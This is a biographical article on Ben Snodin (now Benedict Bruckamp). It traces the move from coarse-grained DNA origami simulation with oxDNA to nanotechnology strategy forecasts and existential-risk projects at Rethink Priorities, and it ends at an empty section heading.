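# Ben Snodin (now Benedict Bruckamp): from DNA simulation to nanotechnology strategy and AI safety

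## Career in outline and doctoral research on simulating DNA

Ben Snodin, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, is an AI safety researcher who worked first in computational chemistry, then in finance, and then on the study of nanotechnology. The doctoral thesis and scientific papers are under the name Ben Snodin.

Most of this career outline is self-reported, drawn from two profiles Snodin wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. According to the earlier profile, Snodin completed a doctorate at Oxford and worked in finance for five years before becoming a Senior Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Snodin joined the research organisation Rethink Priorities in early 2022 and came to lead its General Longtermism team, which later became the Existential Security team. Snodin also co-founded EA Pathfinder and co-led it from April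 to September 2022. The current profile, under the name Bruckamp, lists later jobs without dates: project manager at the UK AI Security Institute, contract research engineer for the evaluation group METR, and now research scientist at SaferAI, in charge of its model evaluations. Snodin also served on the secretariat of the first International AI Safety Report.

Much of the later work is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and then to do it. Longtermism, which is influential within the movement, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

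The doctorate covered none of this, but it gave Snodin a working knowledge of one existing branch of nanotechnology. That branch is some way from atomically precise manufacturing, the proposed assembly of products atom by atom, which Snodin later studied.

### A model between atoms and elastic rods

In *Simulating large DNA nanostructures with a coarse-grained model*, Snodin (2015) studied how certain DNA structures assemble themselves and what shape they take. Snodin wrote the thesis at Hertford College, under the chemist Jonathan Doye, for a degree in physical and theoretical chemistry. People often call the work physics, which is a fair description of its methods.

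DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. Each has a piece of sugar and phosphate backbone and one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). A pairs with T and G with C, so the order of the bases determines which strands will stick together. DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, uses this pairing to build shapes. Many short "staple" strands fold one long "scaffold" strand, typically about 7,500 bases, by each binding two or more separate stretches of it and pulling them together. The method was already reliable in the laboratory when Snodin began, but how the folding happens was much less clear.

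A simulation that follows every atom could in principle show a DNA origami forming, but it has to compute the forces on all the atoms of the DNA and the surrounding water. In 2015 the longest runs reached microseconds. Base pairs rarely form or break on that timescale, and an origami needs thousands of pairs to form. At the other extreme, polymer theory treats DNA as a continuous flexible chain, which takes little computation, but the chain can never separate into two strands. In *Coarse-graining DNA for simulations of DNA nanotechnology*, a 2013 overview, Doye, Ouldridge and colleagues, including Snodin, argued for a model between these extremes. To be useful, it would need realistic three-dimensional geometry, the right melting behaviour and the right stiffness for both single and double strands. Those requirements rule out any basic unit larger than one nucleotide.

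The group's answer was oxDNA, a coarse-grained model, which is to say one that treats groups of atoms as single units so that larger systems and longer times come within reach. Snodin did not invent it. The thesis credits Thomas Ouldridge, Petr Šulc and Lorenzo Rovigatti with creating and improving the model and its code. In oxDNA each nucleotide is one rigid body with three interaction sites, one each for the backbone, stacking and hydrogen bonding. The energy of a configuration is a sum over pairs of nucleotides:

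$$V=\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\left(V_{\text{backbone}}+V_{\text{stack}}+V'_{\text{exc}}\right)+\sum_{\text{other pairs}}\left(V_{\text{HB}}+V_{\text{cross stack}}+V_{\text{exc}}+V_{\text{coax stack}}\right)$$

The first sum covers nucleotides next to each other on a strand. The backbone term keeps them connected, the stacking term lowers the energy when their flat bases lie on top of one another, and the excluded-volume term $V'_{\text{exc}}$ stops them from overlapping. In the second sum, $V_{\text{HB}}$ represents the hydrogen bonding that joins A to T and G to C, and $V_{\text{exc}}$ again prevents overlap. Cross-stacking acts between diagonally opposite bases in a helix. Coaxial stacking acts between bases that sit next to each other in a helix but are not neighbours on the same strand, as happens at a break in one strand. The model does not simulate water explicitly, but includes its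 effects through these terms and the simulated heat bath.

The modellers worked "top-down". They adjusted the model's terms until it reproduced measured properties of DNA, such as the temperature at which short double helices separate into single strands, rather than deriving the terms from more detailed simulations. This made the model fast enough that a single graphics processor could handle systems of up to about 10,000 base pairs.

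### Salt, grooves and twist

The original model had defects that had little effect on simulations of short strands but a larger effect on those of origami. Snodin, Randisi and colleagues (2015) corrected several of them in *Introducing Improved Structural Properties and Salt Dependence into a Coarse-Grained Model* and called the result oxDNA2. The paper has eleven authors, and the thesis describes Snodin as the largest contributor.

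The biggest addition concerns salt. DNA's phosphate groups carry negative charge, so strands repel one another, and dissolved ions screen that repulsion. The old model worked at one sodium concentration only, 0.5 moles per litre (M), where the screening is so strong that the repulsion can pass for a slightly fatter backbone. Physiological conditions are nearer 0.15 M. The new version has an explicit term for the repulsion, taken from the Debye–Hückel theory of charges in solution, which Wang and Pettitt had earlier tried in oxDNA:

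$$V_{\text{DH}}=\sum_{ij}\frac{(q_{\text{eff}}\,e)^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0\epsilon_r}\,\frac{\exp(-r_{ij}/\lambda_{\text{DH}})}{r_{ij}},\qquad \lambda_{\text{DH}}=\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_0\epsilon_r k_B T}{2N_A e^2 I}}$$

Here $V_{\text{DH}}$ is the electrostatic energy, and the sum runs over pairs of nucleotides $i$ and $j$ that are not neighbours on a strand. The distance between their backbone sites is $r_{ij}$, $e$ is the elementary charge, and $q_{\text{eff}}$ is a dimensionless number that scales the charge on each site. The permittivity of the vacuum is $\epsilon_0$, and $\epsilon_r$ is the relative permittivity of water, which the group fixed at 80. The Debye length $\lambda_{\text{DH}}$ is the distance over which the repulsion fades. It depends on the temperature $T$ and the salt concentration $I$, and quadrupling the salt concentration halves it. Boltzmann's constant is $k_B$, and Avogadro's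 number is $N_A$.

The only free parameter was $q_{\text{eff}}$. The group set it by computing melting temperatures for double helices of 5 to 15 base pairs at salt concentrations from 0.1 to 0.5 M and comparing them with the predictions of the SantaLucia model. That model is a standard set of rules that summarises melting experiments, so the salt term is based on experiment only indirectly. The best overall value was 0.815, and the best values for individual lengths lay between 0.75 and 0.95. The group calls the electrostatics crude and restricts the fit to 0.1 M and above. The extra term makes each step slower, so a ten-base-pair helix took 1.4 times as long to simulate as before at 0.5 M, and 1.7 times as long at 0.1 M.

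The group also made two changes to the model's shape. One was to its grooves, which were equal in the old model, whereas real DNA has one wide groove and one narrow one. The group made them unequal by moving the backbone site by an angle of 20°, and checked the
change against an experiment on three-armed DNA tiles. The arms of a three-tile cluster pointed out of its plane in the direction the experiment implied when the grooves were unequal, but in the wrong direction when they were equal.

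The second change was to the helix's pitch, the number of base pairs in one full turn. A tiny error in pitch adds up over thousands of base pairs and twists a whole origami. The group used three origami bundles of roughly 15,000 nucleotides each, which Dietz and colleagues had built and measured. It reduced some excess twist at breaks and junctions, then raised the pitch from 10.36 to 10.55 base pairs per turn so that the bundle designed to be straight came out straight. That bundle's agreement with experiment (0.2° of twist against 0°) is therefore a result of fitting, and the other two bundles are a fairer test. The simulation matched experiment for the right-handed bundle, giving 26.9° against a measured 26° ± 5°. For the left-handed bundle it gave the right direction but too little twist, 22.2° against 31° ± 5°.

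The paper also used new measurements on hairpins, single strands folded back on themselves, to separate two stacking strengths that the old model had treated as equal. Runs of A are stiffer than runs of T, and the fitted strength was about 7.5% above the old shared value for A-on-A stacking and about 7.5% below it for T-on-T. The difference matters because designers often use runs of T as flexible linkers.

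### Folding an origami in simulation

Snodin's most ambitious simulation aimed to show an origami folding from loose strands. The work appears in his thesis and in the journal article *Direct simulation of the self-assembly of a small DNA origami* (2016). A full-size origami was still too large to simulate, so the target had 384 base pairs, about a twentieth of the usual size. Its scaffold had 24 stretches, or domains, of 16 bases each, and each of the twelve staples bound two domains. The simulations used the original oxDNA model, in which all bases bind with equal strength.

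Even so, each run took several months on a graphics processor and covered at most a few seconds of real time, by a conversion that Snodin describes as very rough. To limit the time strands spent drifting, Snodin used a scaffold concentration of 7.7 micromolar, roughly a thousand times what experimenters normally use. In one set of runs the staples outnumbered the scaffold seventeen to one, and in the other there was exactly one copy of each.

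With the excess of staples, the origami never finished folding. Four runs at 65 °C ended with 20, 18, 18 and 10 of the 24 domains correctly bound. The main obstacle was what Snodin calls blocking. Each staple has two places to bind, and if a second copy takes the second place before the first copy reaches it, neither can finish binding. At 65 °C some of these blocks never cleared. Heating to 70 °C cleared some of them, but correctly bound staples also came loose and new blocks formed at about the same rate.

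Blocking is impossible with only one copy of each staple, and one of four such runs at 60 °C formed a complete origami in under three seconds of simulated time. Snodin thought the other three would probably have finished too, given longer. Of the five temperatures tried, from 50 to 70 °C, 60 °C worked best. In colder runs, staples stuck to the wrong parts of the scaffold and stayed there, while in hotter ones they bound slowly and fell off more often.

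The staples mostly attached independently, in no fixed order, except at junctions where two staples cross between the same pair of helices. Once three of the four domains around such a junction had bound, the fourth bound much faster because the scaffold was already in the right position.

The simulation's crowding exaggerates blocking compared with a real test tube, because it speeds up the arrival of rival staples without speeding up the second step of binding. The model also overestimates how stable wrong pairings are, and the sequences in this design made them more likely. But a real origami has many more staples, and some must join distant parts of the scaffold, which gives rival staples more time to bind. Snodin pointed to an experiment on a DNA "walker" in which a similar effect appeared at only 50 nanomolar. Blocking would also help explain why Ke and coworkers got high yields from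 staples with one long middle section and shorter ends. The long section binds first, and copies that can reach only the short sections soon drop off. The mechanism is plausible and has some indirect support. Snodin expected slow cooling to clear the blocks at ordinary concentrations.

Snodin then tried to avoid the crowding by using forward flux sampling, a method for estimating the rates of events too rare to simulate directly. It saves configurations at a series of checkpoints between a starting state and an end state, launches many runs from each, and records what fraction reach the next checkpoint before falling back to the start. Multiplying those fractions by the rate at which runs leave the starting state gives the rate of the whole event. This allowed realistic concentrations, 10 nanomolar for the scaffold and 50 for each staple, in a similar design with eight staples of three domains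 each. Under those conditions one staple almost always finished binding before the next arrived, which makes blocking unlikely in an origami this small. But there are 735,471 possible combinations with eight domains bound, and Snodin could sample only a few of them, so he treated the overall rate and the preferred pathways with caution.

### The shape of a finished origami

The last research chapter of the thesis moved from folding to the finished structure, which was also the subject of a January 2019 paper, *Coarse-grained modelling of the structural properties of DNA origami*. In it, Snodin, Schreck and colleagues used oxDNA2 to explain a feature that Rothemund had seen in his first images. The helices in a flat origami bow apart between junctions and come together at them, forming what the paper calls a weave pattern.

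Rothemund had suggested two causes, electrical repulsion between helices and the local geometry of the junctions. Removing the electrostatic term from the simulation shrank the weave by only about 20%, so repulsion is only part of the cause. Simulations of a single junction showed that its arms tend to bend slightly away from each other, and the weave grew with temperature in runs at 270, 300 and 330 kelvin. The average gap between helix axes was about 3.25 nanometres, compared with about 2.95 from X-ray scattering of a related tube and about 3 from Rothemund's images. The simulated figure is a little high, though the tube and the surface on which Rothemund's samples lay would both tend to hold the helices closer together.

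The stricter comparison was with a three-dimensional origami whose structure another group had determined by cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. The average simulated structure differed from the measured one by 0.84 nanometres (the root-mean-square distance between corresponding points). The microscope's resolution was 0.97 nanometres at the core and 1.4 at the edge, so a much closer match would have meant little. Earlier simulations that modelled every atom had differed from the measured structure by 1.1 nanometres, or 0.9 with extra constraints to hold the structure in shape.

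An isolated junction in oxDNA wrongly twists to the left, whereas real ones usually twist to the right. Snodin and colleagues argue that this matters little in an origami, where the surrounding helices force each junction into a nearly untwisted position, and the comparison with microscopy supports them. The error casts more doubt on their other finding, a faint out-of-plane ripple in flat origami, because the ripple comes from that same twist and they knew of no experiment that had reported it.

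### Later use of the model, and the years in finance

Researchers still use oxDNA. *How We Simulate DNA Origami*, a 2025 tutorial, recommends it for origami but advises against it for systems that depend on charged surfaces, lipids or unusual base pairings. *Interfacial Packing of DNA Nanostars Regulates Dynamics on Synthetic Cell Membranes* (2026) cites Snodin's 2015 paper. *Visualizing Poloidal Orientation in DNA Minicircles*, a 2025 study of tiny DNA rings, used a different model after such rings had kinked or unravelled in earlier oxDNA2 simulations. The simulation package LAMMPS added a successor, oxDNA3, in its version of 30 March 2026. LAMMPS's *pair_style oxdna3/excv command* page lists the accompanying paper as still in preparation, and its named authors include Doye and Ouldridge but not Snodin.

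Snodin had left the field by then. Both profiles mention five years in finance as a quantitative analyst, which generally involves building mathematical models of prices and risks. Neither names an employer or gives dates. The thesis dates from the summer of 2015, and Snodin moved to Rethink Priorities in early 2022 after a period at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the five years would fit after the doctorate. The 2019 paper doesn't confirm or rule this out, because it develops work already in the thesis and could have been published while Snodin, its first author, was employed elsewhere.

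## The case for studying advanced nanotechnology, 2020 to 2022

After working in finance, Snodin became a Senior Research Scholar in the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year salaried scheme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute wanted scholars to choose projects by considering which actions do most for the long-term future, a field of study it called "macrostrategy". On its page about the *Research Scholars Programme*, it described a job with few fixed duties, in which scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. They could take on six-week projects under a supervisor, and in the second year they spent three to six months on a larger one. The senior post was for people with substantial research experience, such as a doctorate.

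Snodin used this freedom to study nanotechnology. Snodin finished the resulting essay, *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, at Rethink Priorities and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022. By then Snodin had thought about the subject on and off for about 20 months, the equivalent of nine months full-time, which puts the start around September 2020. The essay discusses what longtermists should do now about a technology that may never exist. Snodin warns throughout that its probabilities are rough guesses and liable to change.

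### From ribosomes to nanofactories

The idea of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, with much more physics, in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed factories in which tiny machines would move reactive molecules into position and bond them together, building large objects with atomic precision. People use the term APM loosely, so Snodin gave three definitions, each narrower than the last.

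Core APM is any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in living cells, are a natural example. Complex APM is closer to what Drexler had in mind: an intricate system of very stiff machines that work in a vacuum, perform many operations per second, and feed their output to larger and larger assemblers until the product reaches everyday size. Consequential APM is complex APM that can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product in three days or less.

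Drexler's figures are $1 per kilogram and three hours. Snodin's definition of consequential APM allows a price 1,000 times higher and a speed 24 times lower, but Snodin thought a technology that met it would still be extremely important. One reader of the essay doubted this, calculating that at $1,000 per kilogram an ordinary silicon solar cell would cost about $5 per watt, far more than solar cells already cost. If so, the importance of consequential APM must come mostly from the quality of its products, which the definition does not quantify.

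Snodin gives several reasons why such a system might work, but stresses that they are intuitions, not proofs. Stiff parts that move very short distances can move very often. Small machines can also work in enormous numbers. A cubic centimetre has room for a trillion assembly systems a thousandth of a millimetre across, whereas a single atomic force microscope, which can move individual atoms, takes up at least that much space. Some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes, so nanoscale machinery can make its own weight in product quickly. If the machinery could also build copies of itself from common elements such as carbon, it might be cheap. But bacteria and ribosomes are evidence only for core APM, and nature has no example of complex APM.

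Snodin then widened the subject to "advanced nanotechnology", meaning any nanoscale machinery that gives fine control of nanoscale processes and can manufacture at least roughly as well as consequential APM. A future technology might use softer machines, or rely less on mechanical positioning, and still have the same consequences. Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there was about an 80% chance it would look unlike complex APM. The wider category makes sense for someone who cares about effects rather than mechanisms, but it makes the forecasts harder to check because it includes unspecified technologies, which can't be criticised in detail as Drexler's designs can.

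### Effects on existential risk

Snodin saw about a 70% chance of very dramatic effects if the technology arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The most direct danger is that cheap, general-purpose manufacturing devices would let many people make nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. Governments that kept such devices out of private hands might still use them to build weapons more dangerous than any they have now. Snodin thought some states might want even a weapon that could kill everyone, and pointed to Soviet work on making smallpox deadlier and able to defeat vaccines.

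Snodin grouped these dangers with "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating machines turn the whole world into copies of themselves. A commenter objected that living things are already self-replicating nanoscale machines, and that none of the millions of kinds has come close to doing this. Predators and food shortages limit their spread, and an organism that does well in one environment tends to do badly in others. The commenter added that a weapon that would destroy its owner makes a poor threat. Drexler himself told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that published *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* in 2015, that grey goo could not happen by accident and that other risks were more likely and would come sooner. Snodin's argument would be only slightly weaker without grey goo, since the other dangers require only very good manufacturing.

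The same manufacturing might lower the risk. States might replace nuclear and biological weapons with ones that are more useful and less likely to end civilisation. After a global disaster, survivors might be able to make medicines and food without supply chains. Some effects could raise or lower the risk. For example, swarms of insect-sized drones could stop a terrorist from building a bomb, or keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

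Snodin expected advanced nanotechnology to have its first big effect through computers. Better and cheaper hardware could make transformative AI arrive sooner, with whatever risks and benefits that carries. Overall, Snodin was very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad for the world.

### Whether anyone could build it

Snodin used "feasible in principle" to mean that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology, whatever the cost. Snodin gave complex APM a 50% chance of being feasible, and gave consequential APM a 10–50% chance if complex APM is feasible. Together these imply a 5–25% chance for consequential APM. Snodin's guess for advanced nanotechnology was higher, at 20–70%, because the category is much wider.

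One of Snodin's reasons was that nobody had shown Drexler's proposals to be impossible, although some people had presumably tried. Open Philanthropy had found the scientific record inconclusive. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what his proposed factories would achieve. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though it may have been criticizing an older and vaguer version of the idea. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones accepts that machines can work at the level of single molecules, as they do in cells. But he thinks *Nanosystems* substantially underestimates friction at that scale, and he doubts that anyone could get from soft, biological machines to the hard ones Drexler describes.

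A commenter on the essay pointed out that the shortage of published refutations is weak evidence. Scientists who decide that the idea won't work have little reason to write a paper saying so, since it wouldn't help their own research or careers. Snodin agreed about the incentives but still counted the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence.

The commenter also listed places where *Nanosystems* might fail. Some of the best nanoscale bearings, made from nested carbon nanotubes, seem to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's numbers. A very stiff robot arm is little use if the object it is working on wobbles relative to the arm. Detailed simulations of moving parts are hard to extend beyond picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so designers could not easily find such problems on a computer.

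*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist, describes an attempt to build objects from diamond-like materials. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose chief members were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began the work in the early 2000s. The first step was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break that bond without pulling the cargo back off the surface. In one of the group's simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably, which the physicist found surprising.

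The experiments did not get far enough to test this. Philip Moriarty's team at Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poorly resolved images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon, where it used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch.

This is good evidence against one route, the "hard path", in which researchers use microscope tips to assemble stiff materials directly. Snodin already thought that route less promising than the "soft path", which starts with proteins, DNA or similar molecules as building materials. The physicist, too, was far more optimistic about nanotechnology in general than about diamond, and in the comments gave diamond-based factories at most a 10% chance of being possible but was over 95% confident that some self-replicating technology more impressive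 than bacteria is possible. The physicist didn't say how much more impressive, and such a technology could still fall far short of consequential APM.

### The forecasts, and what happens when AI comes sooner

Snodin's median date for the arrival of advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, was 2110. Without that assumption, someone who gives it less than a 50% chance of being feasible would have no median date. The date is distant because progress has been slow. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. Only $10–100 million a year funded work aimed fairly directly at that goal, most of it on the hard path. Companies also have little reason to take the first steps, which have few commercial uses. A year later, the physicist guessed that it would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all, which is not far from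 Snodin's estimate.

For the nearer future, Snodin made two estimates and added them. The first was a 1–2% chance that the technology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Daniel Eth, a former colleague at the institute who had also studied APM, guessed 1% for roughly the same event. The second estimate was for arrival by 2040 after transformative AI, and it multiplies three guesses:

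$$0.16\times 0.50\times 0.40=0.032\approx 3\%$$

Here 0.16 is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, 0.50 is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and 0.40 is the chance that someone develops it between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040. The 0.40 assumes that the technology is feasible and that such AI arrives by 2040. Adding the two estimates gives 4–5%. Snodin sometimes describes the 1–2% as assuming no transformative AI. Strictly, the two estimates could not then be added, but the difference is small because the chance of transformative AI is only 16%.

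Snodin invited readers to use their own numbers. The 16% was an input from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and it now looks low because forecasts of transformative AI have generally moved earlier since then. Views already differed widely in 2023. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader expected a million superintelligent AIs to exist by 2030. The physicist cited the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and thought even that was too high.

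Purely as an illustration, if the 16% were 50% and the rest stayed the same, the 3% would become 10%. If the 16% were 80%, the 3% would become 16%. The 1–2% should also shrink a little, because there would be fewer futures in which nanotechnology could come first.

The 40% would probably change too. People who raise the first number usually expect transformative AI earlier, which would leave more time for it to help develop nanotechnology before 2040. AI that arrives in 2030 would have ten years to do so, compared with two years if it arrives in 2038. If the chance of AI were 50% and the 40% rose to 60%, the product would be 15%.

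How far it should rise depends on what would hold the AI back. The physicist expected experiments to be the bottleneck, since people would still have to prepare samples and maintain equipment, and an automated laboratory would take years to build. The reader who expected superintelligence by 2030 thought the work could go much faster with AIs directing human workers, and guessed a 50% chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind within a few years. Snodin's last two factors multiply to 20% for a similar question, which puts his estimate between these positions.

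The 1–2% estimate drew the sharpest criticism. The commenter who had questioned *Nanosystems* called it "astonishingly high" and put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The commenter argued that no existing research programme would lead to advanced nanotechnology by 2040, and that getting there would take several successive breakthroughs from a small number of researchers. Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a relevant startup 20 years earlier, thought that about a billion dollars and an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could probably develop the technology in under ten years. But McCluskey could not see what would trigger such an effort, and agreed that the profit motive was weak.

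Snodin accepted that the world was not on track, but defended the higher number by arguing that 99.99% confidence is very hard to justify and that, in the most extreme scenarios, some assumption that seemed solid usually turns out to be false. In Snodin's main scenario, AI too weak to count as transformative would still greatly speed up the relevant science. Snodin also saw a very small chance that the problem is easier than it looks, because perhaps nobody has really tried.

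The commenter answered that this kind of general caution can lead to giving the same probability to a series of increasingly specific scenarios, which cannot be right. The commenter also expected little help from machine learning, because the structures in question are so unlike the ones it has data on. Snodin welcomed the answer and had little to add. The commenter did give about a 1% chance by 2040 to a more modest technology, perhaps a hundred times as productive as biology at making the sorts of things biology already makes, so part of the disagreement comes from the definition. On the technology as Snodin defined it, the commenter has the stronger argument about conventional research, and the 1–2% estimate depends mainly on what AI can do before it becomes transformative.

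### Why Snodin wanted a few people on it

The argument for more research has four premises: advanced nanotechnology could have dramatic effects on existential risk, there is a small but non-negligible chance that it arrives within 20 years even without transformative AI, very little good work exists on how to prepare, and more work could make progress. The third premise was the easiest to support. Snodin knew of nobody else in effective altruism who was spending much time on the subject, and considered the movement's most notable public work to be a seven-year-old report that Open Philanthropy, its publisher, called a "shallow investigation".

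The second premise faces the strongest challenge. If the commenter's estimate is right, the case mostly fails. Snodin told the commenter that a convincing demonstration of this would be "pretty valuable" and offered to support work on it. That is a fair answer, since a few months of research would be little effort if it showed the area to be unimportant. But it only supports trying to settle the question, not creating a permanent field.

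On the fourth premise, Snodin admitted that there were no tangible interventions yet and proposed three projects. Researchers could plan what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, and keep that plan in reserve. They could also forecast particular capabilities, or identify the research groups and bottlenecks that would give early warning of fast progress.

Snodin wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, and perhaps the equivalent of four full-time researchers within five. Over the previous five years, the field had had the equivalent of at most half a full-time researcher. For a researcher equally suited to nanotechnology strategy, biological risk, AI safety and AI governance, Snodin would have ranked nanotechnology slightly below the others.

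Snodin argued for an early start because some of the work has to happen in order. Concepts take time to develop and people take time to learn a field, so suddenly adding staff later could not fully make up for a late start. Much of the work could still wait for warning signs, since he expected a long and visible period of development, probably with companies and universities working openly. Even a secret project might be noticed when the relevant academics stopped publishing, and most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought a close observer was very unlikely to be taken by surprise. Together, these points justify a small team that watches for changes, which is about what Snodin asked for.

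The warning signs since then are mixed. Snodin had named protein engineering and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as relevant to the soft path. Both have done well, and work on protein design and AlphaFold won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Snodin was looking for the use of protein structures to hold and position other molecules during assembly, and better protein design only prepares for that.

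There is less to report on the hard path. Merkle and Freitas have continued to produce designs. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025), written with a co-author, proposes a transistor of 7,694 atoms. Rintamaki has been reviewing Drexler's book chapter by chapter in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, but lists the chapters on errors, energy loss and mechanical assembly, which cover much of what is disputed, as still to come.

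A more awkward objection is that studying the technology might speed it up. A map of the best technical routes would help anyone who wanted to build it, and even public discussion could create excitement. Snodin thought acceleration was probably bad because the effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress might attract more researchers and be hard to reverse, and waiting would allow people to learn more. Snodin's precautions were to choose researchers with good judgement, have them seek advice from others, and perhaps require a trusted person's approval before they shared results more widely. These precautions would help with the most sensitive findings but make it harder for outsiders to check the work.

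Other objections came from readers focused on APM's benefits. One, writing for a group called NanoLab, wanted to develop APM quickly, and another complained that the essay gave no weight to improving billions of lives. Snodin does mention medicine and economic growth in an appendix, but as perhaps less important effects, so the complaint is really about longtermism.

Someone who expects transformative AI soon, and thinks work on its safety can succeed, has a strong reason to work on that instead of nanotechnology. Snodin called this position reasonable but did not share it. The position has become stronger by the essay's reasoning, because Snodin suspected that preparation for nanotechnology would be much less useful if transformative AI came first. A higher chance of such AI by 2040 makes advanced nanotechnology more likely but preparation for it less valuable.

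The essay reached people outside the forum's usual readership. In August 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had a profile, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which rated the problem as potentially a top priority for people with the right fit. The profile draws largely on Snodin's essay and Open Philanthropy's report, so it is not independent support for either. In November Snodin and a colleague released *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, a collection of more than 40 articles sorted by usefulness to newcomers.

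Snodin had expected to spend about a quarter of the following year and about 40% of the next five years on nanotechnology, with perhaps an even chance of spending hardly any time on it in the first year. By 2023, Snodin was managing a team at Rethink Priorities, and the forum posts listed on Snodin's profile for that year are all about other subjects.

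## Starting projects against existential risk at Rethink Priorities, 2022 to 2023

Snodin joined Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit founded in 2018, as a researcher in early 2022, with an essay on nanotechnology still unfinished. In an advertisement for a project founder, Rethink Priorities (2023) described itself as a consultancy, research institute, think tank and incubator, with work on animal welfare, global health, climate change and AI.

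The General Longtermism team was also new in early 2022. Its first leader, Linch Zhang, gave it more freedom than the rest of the organisation had to do things other than research. That year the team was mainly interested in "megaprojects", which would use very large amounts of money and staff to reduce existential risk. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a large source of longtermist funding, and the team spent the winter rethinking its plans. By spring 2023 Snodin led the team, now renamed Existential Security. Zhang, who returned to research, wrote in a forum comment that he had never really wanted to be a manager and that personal circumstances had left him too little time for it.

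### EA Pathfinder

By then, Snodin had already helped to start one organisation, which grew out of a forum post of April 2022. In the post, *Mid-career people*, Snodin urged people aged roughly 27 to 50 to consider leaving their jobs to work at effective altruist organisations. The subtitle addressed the advice to Snodin's 2018 self, who worked in finance. Snodin had worked in finance from roughly 2015 until moving to the Future of Humanity Institute in March 2020, and had seen a 50% chance of going back.

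Much of the post lists beliefs that had held Snodin back, such as that a finance CV would count for little or that a newcomer needs a great new idea. Snodin now thought there were plenty of ideas and too few people with time to develop them. Snodin acknowledged some drawbacks, including short-term grants instead of permanent jobs and a likely pay cut for people in finance or consulting. Snodin also wrote that there was a lot of money for longtermist work, but this was no longer good advice about half a year later.

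In June 2022 Snodin and Claire Boine set up EA Pathfinder, a website where mid-career people could ask one of them for advice. They led it together until Snodin left in September. Rethink Priorities incubated it through its Special Projects team, which runs the operations of new projects so that their founders don't have to.

Boine carried on, and the organisation became Successif. In its 2023 introduction, Successif argued that existing career advice was mostly for young people, while older professionals feared losing salary or seniority, or did not know that their skills were useful outside their field. Successif offered them mentoring, workshops, peer support groups and introductions to employers. It had 102 former advisees, of whom 44 had expressed an interest in global health and development and 38 in AI safety. It has since concentrated on AI, and by July 2025 it had held more than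 400 advising sessions with over 200 people.

These figures count everyone advised, whether or not they changed jobs. One commenter on the 2023 introduction had seen the same difficulty with management coaching, where people often felt they had improved a lot but it wasn't clear that they were doing their jobs any better.

### Asking what the field had achieved

On 11 February 2023, while the team's plans were still unsettled, Snodin asked forum readers for the best examples of work that had concretely and visibly reduced existential risk and was done, or at least inspired, by longtermist effective altruists. Snodin wanted examples that might persuade a sceptical friend. Persuading more people to think about existential risk would not count, nor would good deeds by people with other motives. The question has 118 points on the Bruckamp profile, more than either of Snodin's posts about the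 team that year.

The longest answer, on AI safety, mentioned research on what happens inside AI models, the safety and governance teams at leading AI companies, and "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model without handing it over. The respondent warned that a reduction in risk would be hard to show, because the danger comes from systems more powerful than those that existed at the time. Snodin couldn't tell whether any of the examples had reduced the risk, and thought this might be because he didn't understand well enough how AI would cause a catastrophe.

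Another reader suspected that longtermists had made the danger worse, since Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's writing about the risks of advanced AI may have helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. The person who gave the long answer replied that less cautious people might otherwise have started similar companies a few years later, but neither side had a way to settle this.

Other readers pointed to a United Nations report that used longtermist language, and to a section on the risks of very advanced AI in Britain's national AI strategy, which they linked to a think tank's report. These are signs of influence but fall far short of proving that risk fell. Research on feeding people after a nuclear war, for instance with seaweed or protein made from natural gas, was a better fit because it is easy to see how it could save lives. But the evidence offered that it had reduced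 risk was a survey and a poll, which measure opinion.

Commenters in the thread also argued about longtermism itself. One thought the lack of demonstrable progress was a reason to doubt it in practice. Another answered that the movement was young, and that nobody can measure a fall in the frequency of an event that can happen only once. The first commenter objected that longtermists do put numbers on the risk when they want to show that it is important.

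### The strategy of May 2023

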